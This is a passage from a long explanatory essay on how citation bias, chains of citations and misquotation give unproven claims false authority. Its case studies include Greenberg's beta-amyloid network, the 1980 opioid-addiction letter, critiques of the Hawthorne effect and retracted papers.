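An author can also mislead without misquoting anything. Bishop's calculation about unpublished studies applies equally to studies an author chooses not to cite. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16 (0.80/0.05), and a null result divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20). If the odds start even, three significant and three null results make them about 38 to 1 in favour. Four more null results make them about 13 to 1 against. An author who cited only the first six studies could quote them all correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

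Researchers cannot detect omitted studies by checking individual quotations, so they collect all the papers on a question. They list every opportunity to cite, meaning every case in which one paper was already available when another was submitted. They then test which features of the earlier paper made a citation more likely.

Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, studied which papers were cited in research on this chemical, which is used in plastic food containers. Ninety-two papers concluded that it harms human health and 28 that it does not; the rest were mixed or unclear. Papers that concluded it was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited. Duyx and colleagues used the same method for research on chlorinated pools and asthma.

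| | Bisphenol A | Chlorinated pools |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 169 | 36 |
| Opportunities to cite | 12,432 | 570 |
| Citations made | 808 (6.5%) | 191 (34%) |
| Authors concluded harm | 1.65 (1.34–2.03) | 1.8 (1.1–2.9) |
| Data showed harm | 1.48 (1.21–1.80) | 1.4 (0.8–2.3) |
| Citing and cited papers share an author | 5.16 (3.81–6.99) | 5.2 (3.1–8.8) |
| Highly cited authors, compared with little cited ones | 3.32 (2.64–4.18) | 4.1 (2.1–8.0) |

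The last four rows give odds ratios (1 means no difference) with 95% confidence intervals. All except the 1.4 for the pool data are adjusted for study type.

The result for bisphenol A is fairly solid. Two early papers drew more than 50 citations each, but when Urlings and colleagues left them out, the odds ratio for authors' conclusions fell only to 1.53. The evidence from the pool studies is weaker. Without adjustment, the odds ratio for authors' conclusions was 1.4, with an interval that included 1, and the data had no clear effect on citation. Duyx and colleagues suggest that authors can keep track of all the papers in a field of 36 with both sides well represented. They report that 94% of citations went to supportive data in the much more lopsided literature on beta-amyloid in a muscle disease.

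Other results are mixed too. Urlings and colleagues cite their team's review of 52 studies of citation bias, of which 29 found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. The pooled effect was again about 1.5.

In both literatures, who wrote a paper affected how often it was cited more than what it concluded did. One research group wrote 12 of the 36 pool papers, and 11 of those 12 concluded that pools were linked to asthma. If the group's members mostly cited their own earlier work, papers reporting a link would collect extra citations even if nobody avoided the opposing ones. Neither team adjusted the effect of a paper's conclusion for self-citation, so self-citation may explain part of the apparent bias.

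### Which causes need a motive?

In research on bisphenol A, authors seem to have cited papers reporting harm more often whatever they had found themselves, perhaps because a possible danger is the natural way to introduce a study of the chemical. Urlings and colleagues found that agreement between the citing and cited papers made no clear difference to citation (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.79–1.42). This is a reason to doubt that authors cite selectively to support their own conclusions, since those who found no harm should then have preferred papers that agreed with them.

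Several things can skew citations even when no one wants a particular answer. In *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues (2021) point to language, noting that one study found that over 30% of systematic reviews excluded work not published in English. They also mention a tendency to reuse references that appear early in a paper.

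Copying can also concentrate attention on a few papers. In a model by Simkin and Roychowdhury, each scientist cites five papers at random and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. About 44 out of 18,500 papers then get more than 500 citations, the same number as in the physics journal they were modelling. They chose the five papers and the 14% to fit that journal's data, so the match does not prove that scientists work this way. But the model shows that a few papers can become famous without being better than the rest. Copying could enlarge a small advantage for papers reporting harm, but it would not explain why they had one to begin with.

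Most causes of misquotation don't depend on the author having a stake in the answer. An author with no opinion can copy a reference, trust an abstract, misread a table or lose track of references during revision. Saving time is a kind of motive, but it doesn't favour one conclusion over another. Deliberately distorting a source does require a motive, as does citing one's own work to gain credit. Wishful reading falls between these two groups. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* describes "spin" as reflecting a conscious or unconscious wish to present results in the best light.

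The direction of an error is an unreliable guide to its cause. Authors who shorten a finding tend to drop its qualifications, which usually makes the claim stronger, so even honest mistakes may favour the author's case. In the child-poisoning example from de Lacey and colleagues' audit, the author could have left out where and when the estimate came from either to make a point or just to save space.

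## How does a chain of citations make an unproven claim look established?

An author who repeats a claim and cites another paper for it adds a reference but no evidence. If enough authors do this, a reader sees the claim in dozens of papers, always with a citation, and may reasonably take it as settled. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened to one claim in medicine.

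Many researchers believed that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and that it injures the fibres. This protein also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 articles presented the claim as likely or as established fact, and it guided research and treatment trials.

### How Greenberg built the network

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found 766 papers that might discuss muscle disease together with beta amyloid or two molecules involved in making it. Of these, 302 dealt with amyloid in inclusion body myositis, and 242 of those discussed the specific molecules. Greenberg then collected every statement about the claim, along with its citations.

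Greenberg's citation network links two papers only where one cites the other in connection with this particular claim, whereas most citation networks use whole reference lists. Greenberg graded the 675 such citations made by October 2007 as supportive (636), neutral (18) or critical (21). Greenberg also sorted the papers into those with experimental data on patients' muscle, reviews, experiments on cells and animals, and everything else.

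A colleague checked the extracted statements and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with data on patients. For the rest, the results depend on one person's reading, and Greenberg accepts that people can reasonably interpret the same text differently. The counts of citations to data papers are the most reliable results, because the colleague checked those papers and counting citations takes little judgement.

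### How a computer finds the authorities

To find the most influential papers, Greenberg used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for web pages. Each paper has an authority score, which is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and a hub score, which is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. The computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the ranking stops changing.

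Suppose reviews X and Y each cite data papers A and B, while review Z cites only data paper C. If all hub scores start at 1, A and B get authority scores of 2 and C gets 1. The hub scores of X and Y rise to 4 (2 + 2), while Z stays at 1. A and B reach 8 in the next round and 32 in the round after that, while C stays at 1. Paper A has only twice as many citations as C, but its lead keeps growing because the reviews that cite it also cite another high-scoring paper.

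In the amyloid network, four of the ten papers with the most authority had data on patients, five studied cell or animal models, and one was a review. All ten supported the claim, but six had no data on whether patients' muscle contains these molecules.

Greenberg treats authority as a measure of what the research community believes. He calculates it only from the pattern of citations, so a true claim with the same pattern would get the same result. He did no experiments to test whether the claim he studied was true.

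### The papers that hardly anyone cited

Six papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands.

Two more of the six papers came from the laboratory that published the four supportive data papers. Its researchers found two of the molecules in regenerating muscle fibres in every other muscle disease they examined, so those two were not specific to inclusion body myositis. They also found that macrophages, immune cells that invade the muscle, produced all three molecules, which offered another explanation for the amyloid.

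The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, an average of about 50 each, and the six critical papers received 6%, an average of about two each. All ten had been in print for about 12 years, so late publication does not explain why the critical papers were cited less.

The quality of the data doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The four supportive papers did not report how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its larger precursor protein. Two of the papers probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

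Greenberg suggests that negative results spread poorly because researchers have little more to write about something they did not find. This may well be true of the results from the three independent laboratories, but it is less convincing for the macrophage paper, which reported a positive finding. The researchers who wrote it cited other data papers on beta amyloid 104 times but never cited this one.

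The imbalance was even greater in 17 papers on animals and cell cultures, whose experiments were relevant to patients only if the claim was true. Of their 32 citations to data on patients, 31 went to the four supportive papers. Some of the experiments used mice or cells altered to overproduce the protein from which beta amyloid comes. If the critical data were right, these mice and cells would be no better as models of inclusion body myositis than of any other disease in which muscle regenerates. Other papers then cited the models as support for the claim.

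This is an extreme case. In research on bisphenol A, Urlings and colleagues found that papers concluding harm were only about 1.5 times as likely to be cited.

### How 55 citations become 1,023 paths

Amplification makes a claim look better supported through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths.

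Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, count three paths when paper A cites B and B cites C: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C.

Citation paths multiply quickly, as a small example shows. Suppose one paper publishes data on a claim, and ten later papers contain no data but each cite the data paper and every earlier paper among the ten. The first of the ten makes one citation, the second makes two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. A path from any of them to the data can pass through any selection of the papers in between. Each new paper therefore doubles the total number of paths and adds one more, so ten papers produce 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, paths to the same data.

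| Later papers | Citations | Paths to the data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

(With ten later papers, another 1,013 paths end at a paper without data.)

If the ten authors had cited only the data paper, there would be ten citations and ten paths. Greenberg likewise argues that the amyloid papers could have kept amplification to a minimum by citing only papers with data. Citing a review is a problem only when an author uses it as evidence for an experimental result reported in another paper.

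But much of the 777-fold growth is arithmetic, since paths would also multiply for a true claim if authors cited one another as often. Someone reading a paper sees a sentence with a few references after it, not 220,553 paths. In a later article on the method, *Understanding belief using citation networks* (2011), Greenberg writes that published statements gain credibility when citations follow them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a claim with 1,000 paths is more convincing than one with 100.

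Most of the paths ran through a few reviews, which is more informative than the number of paths. One review lay on 63% of all paths, compared with 2% for a randomly chosen paper. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four random papers. Greenberg reports that reviews did not mention the critical data, except for one critical paper that some authors cited as if it supported the claim. Authors who relied on these reviews would therefore have learned of the supportive data but probably not of the critical data.

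### Citations that changed the claim

That paper reported on five patients. Three had neither beta amyloid nor its precursor protein, and the other two had the molecules in only a few fibres. Three later papers nevertheless cited these results as confirming the claim. Greenberg calls this citation diversion, which means citing a source but changing what it says. It is a kind of quotation error, although Greenberg allows that whether such data "confirm" the claim is open to interpretation.

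Within ten years the three citations had led to 7,848 supportive paths. These were only 3.6% of the total, so the claim would have looked almost as well supported without them.

The earlier an error occurs, the more paths it affects. In the ten-paper example, 512 of the 1,023 paths run through the earliest paper's citation of the data, so a misquotation there would affect about half of all paths. The same mistake in the last paper would affect only one. Yet all ten papers cite the data paper directly, so any later author could have found an earlier mistake by reading it.

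Greenberg found other distortions in the citations for a related claim, that beta amyloid appears in muscle before other abnormalities do. If it does appear first, it could be the cause of the disease. The claim appeared in 27 papers with 37 supporting citations. Nine of the citations (24%) were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper contained no statement on the order of events. Auditors would count these as major errors, and 24% is three times the average rate of major quotation errors in medicine, though a figure based on only 37 citations is imprecise.

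Other authors turned a hypothesis into a fact when they cited it, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation. The researchers in one of the data papers had written that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Researchers who later cited them stated as fact that the deposits came before the other damage. In another case, researchers wrote that their own earlier studies had "demonstrated" the order of events. Of the three papers they cited, two had offered that order as a hypothesis and the third did not mention it.

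Transmutation can happen without anyone inventing a result, if each author drops a word such as "may". Other authors similarly left out the hospital setting when they cited a 1980 letter on opioid addiction that Chen and colleagues describe. A reader who checks only the latest paper's reference might find a source that states the claim just as firmly, and would have to check that source's own references to find the hypothesis.

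A bibliographic error can also make a claim look better supported. Greenberg found seven papers that cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in all. One reference gave pages 333–334 of a journal volume, but the abstract was on pages A333–A334 of a supplement. Omitting the letter and the supplement number hid the fact that the source was an abstract, without a full account of the methods and data. Greenberg calls this "back door invention", because the claim enters the literature without the usual peer review.

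Greenberg defines this as a way of fooling readers, but acknowledges elsewhere in the article that such distortions may come from negligence. The copied misprints in physics references make that plausible. Greenberg's last category, title invention, covers papers whose titles state experimental results when the papers report no such experiments.

### The same distortions in grant proposals

Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and the agency released nine, all of which it had funded. Eight contained citation bias or some form of invention. Of their 23 citations to data on patients, 20 were to supportive papers, two misrepresented a critical paper as supportive, and one presented critical content as critical.

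In one proposal, the applicants justified their research by stating that the accumulation of amyloid-related proteins "is an early event in the disease", citing two papers. One paper presented this only as a hypothesis. The other called it likely and cited the first as support.

This shows that researchers used distorted citations when they applied for funding, but not that the distortions helped them get it. Greenberg would have needed to compare the funded proposals with rejected ones to establish that. However, the agency requires a strong hypothesis based on current literature, which gives applicants a reason to present a popular claim as well supported.

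### Would balanced citation have changed the result?

Greenberg tested the effect of citation bias by simulating a network in which every author who supported the claim also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones.

Greenberg concludes that authority came from the bias against critical data, and that researchers would have been evenly divided without that bias. The first conclusion is reasonable. But Kleinberg's method made the simulation's result close to inevitable, because the same reviews that had given the supportive papers their high scores were made to cite the critical papers too.

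The simulation does not show what researchers would have believed, and counting citations cannot show which data are better. Someone who read both sets of data might have rejected the claim because few patients had affected fibres, or might have trusted the supportive laboratory's methods more.

### Information cascades

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. In a cascade, even sensible, honest people can follow the prevailing view instead of their own evidence because they see some advantage in doing so.

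Suppose researchers study a question one after another, each using a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each researcher knows the earlier researchers' conclusions but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, researchers follow their own test.

If the first two researchers both get the wrong answer, the third should agree with them even if their own test gives the opposite result, because two results outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that, so later tests no longer affect the conclusion. Each test has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the chance that the first two are both wrong is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and the chance that both are right is 49% (0.7 × 0.7). If they disagree, their results cancel out and the process starts again with the next two researchers. The overall chance of a false consensus is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

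Adding more researchers does not reduce that risk, but if 100 of them published their results and someone pooled the data, the majority would almost never be wrong. Agents in a deep-research system could face the same risk if they pass on conclusions without the evidence.

The amyloid literature only partly fits this model. Many authors had no data of their own to set aside, and Greenberg thinks many may not have known about the critical papers. The laboratory with results on both sides fits better, but it had helped to create the prevailing view.

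Greenberg also points out that citations in the network were concentrated on a few papers, as one would expect in a cascade. This is weak evidence of one, because Simkin and Roychowdhury's model of authors copying references produces a similar concentration without assuming anything about what authors believe.

In theory, cascades collapse when people see good contrary evidence. Greenberg doubts that this happens reliably in medicine, where repeating an accepted claim can help a researcher publish and win grants. Researchers funded to study the claim then have a further reason to interpret their results in its favour. Greenberg adds that many cascades in medicine probably rest on sound data, with authors sensibly trusting their colleagues.

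### What later studies found

Greenberg's study covers only one claim, so it can't show how common these distortions are. Others have since applied the method to different claims, with mixed results.

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, examined how reviewers cited trials of whether changing the fat in their diet helps people who already have heart disease. Four randomised trials from the 1960s had tested this. The researcher who ran the Oslo trial thought it supported the diet, while those who ran the other three thought theirs did not. No other trials with full results appeared before 1984, so for about 16 years every reviewer had the same four trials to choose from.

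| Reviewers' verdict on the diet | Reviews | Citations to the Oslo trial | Citations to the other three trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 28 | 9 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 29 | 68% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 12 | 26 | 56% |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. This bias barely shows in the overall totals, where the Oslo trial had 57 citations and the other three had 64 combined, but it is clear when the reviews are separated by verdict. The size of the literature can't explain the bias, since there were only four trials to find.

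Leng considers whether reviewers copied incomplete reference lists from one another, as in Greenberg's cascade. They may instead have chosen a trial because it supported what they already believed. The citations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Puy and colleagues examined the often-repeated claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that gave one of these figures or were cited for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data. One document gave 23 citations for the 70% figure, eight of them to sources that did not contain it.

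They report that 60–80% of citation paths end in a source that either gives the figure with neither data nor a citation, or does not contain it at all. But their formula measures the share of documents from which a reader can reach such a source, not the share of paths that end in one, and it includes documents that also lead to real data. Even so, the evidence for the figures is thin.

In their results, authors also added caution to the figures they cited almost as often as they removed it. In 9% of paths an author turned an uncertain figure into a definite one, for instance by changing "approximately 70%" to "70%", and in about 8% an author did the reverse.

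Unlike Greenberg, Puy and colleagues also tested the claims. They ran simulations using the available data on crops and water, and in 95% of them irrigation's share of water withdrawals was between 70% and 85%. The familiar 70% is at the low end of that range, so a claim can spread through poor citations and still be roughly right. The 40% figure was less well supported, as 80% of the simulations for wheat and maize gave a lower share.

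In a simpler case, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the Earth is covered by lichens to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which together had 4,125 citations.

*Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* follows 49 claims about how many American doctors die by suicide. One chain begins with a medical news website, whose writers warned that an accurate estimate was impossible and gave the usual figure as about 300 to 400 doctors a year. A 2017 review cited the website and gave 400 as a reasonable estimate, but for doctors and medical students together. A 2019 article then gave an estimate of 300 doctors, citing the review and a charity's web page that did not contain the claim.

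*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of papers on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Researchers in 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but only two citations went to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. The article presents this as confirmation of Greenberg's findings. But its talk of a "feeding frenzy" among "believers" suggests that its authors had taken a side, which matters because the method depends on how people classify papers.

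The clearest counterexample is *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Daly, Houot and colleagues, 2020). It classified 445 articles that cited an influential 1992 paper proposing that amyloid deposits in the brain drive the disease. Of these, 62% cited the paper neutrally, 35% positively and 3% negatively. Articles against the hypothesis received more citations per year than articles in favour (13.6 versus 7.9), the opposite of what citation bias would predict. Daly and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the charge of "herd-like behaviour" in the field.

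That conclusion is stronger than their method allows. They measured attitudes to a single paper and did not check whether authors had left out critical data, which was the main problem in the muscle research. Positive citations also outnumbered negative ones by 11 to 1. But the study shows that researchers often cite a famous paper without committing to its claim, which is one more reason not to treat citation counts as a measure of belief.

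Most of this work requires a lot of reading, and researchers have begun to automate it. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a language model follows a chain of citations and checks at each step whether the citing text accurately represents the cited paper. This could find dead ends and transmutation, but it would be less useful against citation bias because a paper that nobody cites does not appear in any chain.

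### Misquotations of Greenberg's study

At least two accounts of Greenberg's study get the disease wrong. In 2009 Kent Anderson wrote on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the claim concerned skeletal muscles "in Alzheimer's patients". In *Distortions in Scientific Literature* (2018), Dong, Huang and Zhou repeated the analysis using Greenberg's network, but their title describes the network as "302 Alzheimer's Science Research Papers".

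Both accounts also get a number wrong. Anderson wrote that the four supportive papers received 94% of citations, but they received 94% of the 214 citations to data on patients and about 30% of all 675 citations in the network. Dong and colleagues' figure of 302 is the number of papers on amyloid and inclusion body myositis in general, and only 242 of those discussed the molecules in the claim.

The confusion over the disease probably comes from the abstract of *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, which introduces beta amyloid as a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease and names inclusion body myositis only at the end of the same sentence. A hurried reader could easily remember the more familiar disease. Nothing suggests that Dong and colleagues copied the error from Anderson, so they may have misread the abstract independently.

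*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) avoids this error and describes the study as dealing with a single neuromuscular disorder, although it too gives the number of papers as over 300.

Naming the wrong disease is a minor error for readers interested only in how citations mislead, because Greenberg's argument would work equally well with another example. But it is a major error for readers interested in Alzheimer's disease, because it suggests that Greenberg found the case for amyloid in that disease unfounded, when the study did not examine Alzheimer's.

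## Does correcting a misquoted claim stop it?

When authors keep misquoting a paper, its journal can attach a warning to it, or critics can publish a rebuttal of the claim. Researchers have studied the effects of these corrections in only a few cases. The best-known began with a five-sentence letter about drug addiction.

### What the 1980 letter reported

Porter and Jick (1980), in *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that 11,882 of the 39,946 hospital patients in their files had received at least one narcotic. Among those given narcotics who had no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction and considered one of them major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, even though hospitals used narcotics widely.

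Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000, but that rate is only approximate because Porter and Jick did not say how many of the patients already had a history of addiction. They also gave no doses or lengths of treatment, so a patient who had a single dose counted the same as one who took a drug for weeks. They did not say how they had looked for addiction, or whether anyone had followed the patients after they went home. David Juurlink, a Toronto doctor who later studied the letter's influence, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases. The letter therefore could not show how often people become addicted when they take opioids at home for months, and Porter and Jick did not claim that it did.

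Press accounts differ on the letter's numbers. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* gives nearly 40,000 as the number of patients who received the drugs, but that is the number monitored. The error would make addiction seem less than a third as common as the letter's figures suggest. California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* reproduces a *Los Angeles Times* passage that gives 11,822 patients instead of 11,882, a harmless error. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* miscounts the sentences and reports two cases instead of four. The figure of two may come from Porter and Jick's list of the drugs involved, which mentions meperidine "in two patients".

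### How later authors cited it

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a letter to the same journal, identified 608 articles that had cited Porter and Jick by 30 March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed Porter and Jick's conclusions. They adapted an existing scheme whose eight categories, listed in Becker Medical Library's *Scholarly Publishing Round-up July 2017* (2017), include affirming, contradicting and perfunctory citations. They also recorded whether each article mentioned that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital.

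Leung and colleagues compared Porter and Jick's letter with 11 other stand-alone letters from the same issue of the journal and the four issues on either side. Those letters had a median of 11 citations, and Porter and Jick's had about 55 times as many. Citations of Porter and Jick's letter rose considerably after OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, came on the market in 1995.

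Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not say that the letter's patients were in hospital. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* seems to have merged these two results, reporting that about 80% of citations used the letter to justify opioid treatment.

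Neither percentage is an error rate. For example, an article that cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among hospital patients would count toward the 72.2%, even though it quoted the letter correctly. The more telling number is how many articles used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning the hospital. The published totals put that number between 322 (439 + 491 − 608) and 439, or 53% to 72% of the citing articles.

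Some authors went much further. One, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". That author kept one of Porter and Jick's qualifications but left out the hospital setting and described addiction as impossible rather than rare.

Porter and Jick's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", may have contributed to the misquotation. It does not mention that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction, so an author who read only the title would have seen only the unqualified claim.

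Leung and colleagues also go slightly beyond their figures. They conclude that authors cited the 1980 letter as evidence that addiction was rare with *long-term* opioid therapy, but their counts do not separate long-term from short-term treatment. Many of those authors were probably writing about chronic pain, though the 72.2% does not measure how many.

### Did the citations contribute to the opioid crisis?

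Leung and colleagues write that they "believe" the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Juurlink, who led the analysis, made a stronger claim to CBS News, calling the letter "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers persuade doctors. Counting citations cannot establish this without evidence that the claim reached doctors, that it changed what they prescribed, and that they would have prescribed less without the letter.

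There is good evidence that drug companies used the letter to influence doctors. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched an archive of company documents released through lawsuits and found 3,666 that mentioned at least one of 15 scientific articles, including Porter and Jick's letter. One was a template from Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, for sales staff to use when doctors raised concerns about addiction. It cited the letter and misdescribed how long the patients had taken the drugs. Citation indexes would not count such a document, so the count of 608 articles probably misses much of the letter's use.

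The effect on prescribing is much less clear. Gupta and colleagues state that they cannot estimate it with their methods. A better test would follow doctors who received sales material citing the letter and similar doctors who did not, and compare what the two groups prescribed.

*Time series-based bibliometric analysis of a systematic review of multidisciplinary care* compares citation patterns in research on chronic pain and opioids with overdose deaths. It reports a two-year lag between them from 2004 to 2019 and infers that the research and the crisis influenced each other. But something else could have driven both trends, and the analysis does not isolate the effect of any single letter.

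It is also uncertain whether prescribing would have been different without the letter. Gupta and colleagues list four other articles that companies also used to support the claim that patients rarely become addicted to opioids prescribed for pain. Without Porter and Jick, companies could have relied on those. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, so medical journals were not doctors' only source of false reassurance.

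The letter probably helped to sell opioids, since the companies kept using it, but nobody knows how much. Jick has expressed regret about its later use, and said in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed* that none of his group's nearly 400 other papers on drug safety had ended up in such an unhealthy situation.

### The journal's warning

In 2017 the *New England Journal of Medicine* added an editor's note to the 1980 letter, warning readers that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" it. BuzzFeed News called this an odd correction. The note was about the articles that cited the letter, since the editors did not withdraw the letter or change its figures.

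No one appears to have published a count of citations made to the letter after March 2017, so the effect of the note is unknown. A simple count would not be enough to measure it, because Leung and colleagues found that affirming citations had already become much less common before the note appeared. Comparing the years before and after the note would make a decline that began earlier look like its effect.

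Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* by using a comparison group. They collected over 3,000 letters criticising papers in *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and several physics journals. They matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had a similar number of citations, and followed both for three years after the criticism.

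The criticism made no clear difference to how often papers were cited. In one group of physics journals, the criticised papers were cited slightly more than their matched papers, but this could easily be due to chance. Few later authors mentioned the criticism. In the first few years, about 10% of citations to criticised papers in the general journals, and about 15% in the physics journals, came with a citation to the critical letter. Both shares then declined.

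Chen, Murray and colleagues think that most authors never saw the letters. Those who did cite them tended to work on topics close to the criticised paper, where they were more likely to see the criticism. This is consistent with the explanation, but some authors may have read a letter and found it unconvincing, or cited the paper for something the letter did not dispute. The sample also included some letters that were not really criticism (in a manual check, only 65% of those from the *Proceedings* qualified), which would make any real effect harder to detect. Citation counts also cannot show whether authors began to describe the criticised papers more cautiously.

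### Critiques that authors cite as support

Even authors who cite a critique may misquote it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied three articles critical of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. The name comes from studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, where workers' output supposedly rose whether managers made the lighting brighter or dimmer.

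Franke and Kaul published the first statistical analysis of the Hawthorne factory data in 1978. They did not test for the Hawthorne effect, but they agreed with earlier writers who thought it mistaken or misleading. Jones tested for it in 1992 and found "slender or no evidence" in the data from one workroom. In 2000 Wickström and Bendix argued that the original studies had not shown the effect and that the term was too vague to be useful.

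Letrud and Hernes retrieved 613 peer-reviewed articles citing these critiques. Each classified the articles separately, then they compared results and counted any article they could not agree on as neutral.

| Critique | Articles citing it | Rejected the effect | Neutral | Affirmed the effect | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 |
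| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 40 | 105 | 468 | 404 |

(The last column is part of the one before it.)

Only 40 articles (7%) rejected the effect, while 404 (66%) cited a critique as if it supported the effect. Greenberg found the same kind of citation diversion in three papers on muscle disease, but here most of the articles that cited the critiques did it.

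The 66% depends on a fairly broad definition, and a stricter one would give a lower figure. Most of these authors cited a critique while discussing how to keep the Hawthorne effect out of their own research. This implies that the critique treats the effect as real, but they did not write that Jones or the others had confirmed it. The counts of articles that affirmed the effect depend less on this judgement, though they include some whose authors described the critique correctly and then treated the effect as real anyway.

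Letrud and Hernes think many of these authors had not read the critique or had not understood it. The titles may have played a part. Jones's title, "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?", expresses doubt, and 43% of citing articles used the paper as support, the lowest share of the three. The 1978 title describes the article only as a statistical interpretation of the experiments, and 68% of citing articles used it as support. Three articles can only suggest a link, and the highest share, 79%, was for Wickström and Bendix, whose title also asks a question.

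Another partial explanation is that citation counts tend to miss readers who are convinced by a critique. Someone who stops believing in the Hawthorne effect has little reason to mention it, while someone who still believes in it will mention it when describing an experiment and want a reference. Letrud and Hernes accept that most readers may have changed their minds.

Their choice of articles probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because they included only critiques with many citations. If a critique had persuaded nearly everyone, researchers would have stopped discussing the effect, and the critique might have had too few citations to qualify.

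Letrud and Hernes suggest that the critiques may have increased the number of articles affirming the Hawthorne effect. Their data cannot show this, because they could not compare those articles with what authors would have written without the critiques. Authors who wanted a reference for the effect could have found many others, so the critiques may have given them something to cite without making more of them believe in it.

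### What happens after a retraction

A retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make. It corrects a faulty source, not a misquotation, but citations of retracted papers show how much even a formal, public correction affects what later papers cite.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of the 7,813 retracted papers they found in PubMed. In the full text of open-access articles, they found 13,252 passages citing a retracted paper after the calendar year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

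They found the acknowledgements by searching for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, and by checking whether the article also cited the retraction notice. They then read the results to remove false matches, such as "withdrawal symptoms". The search could have missed an author who called a paper "discredited" without using any of the search words, so 5.4% may be slightly low. But they counted one acknowledgement as covering every mention of a retracted paper in an article, which was generous to authors who mentioned it several times.

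Retraction seems to reduce citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that.

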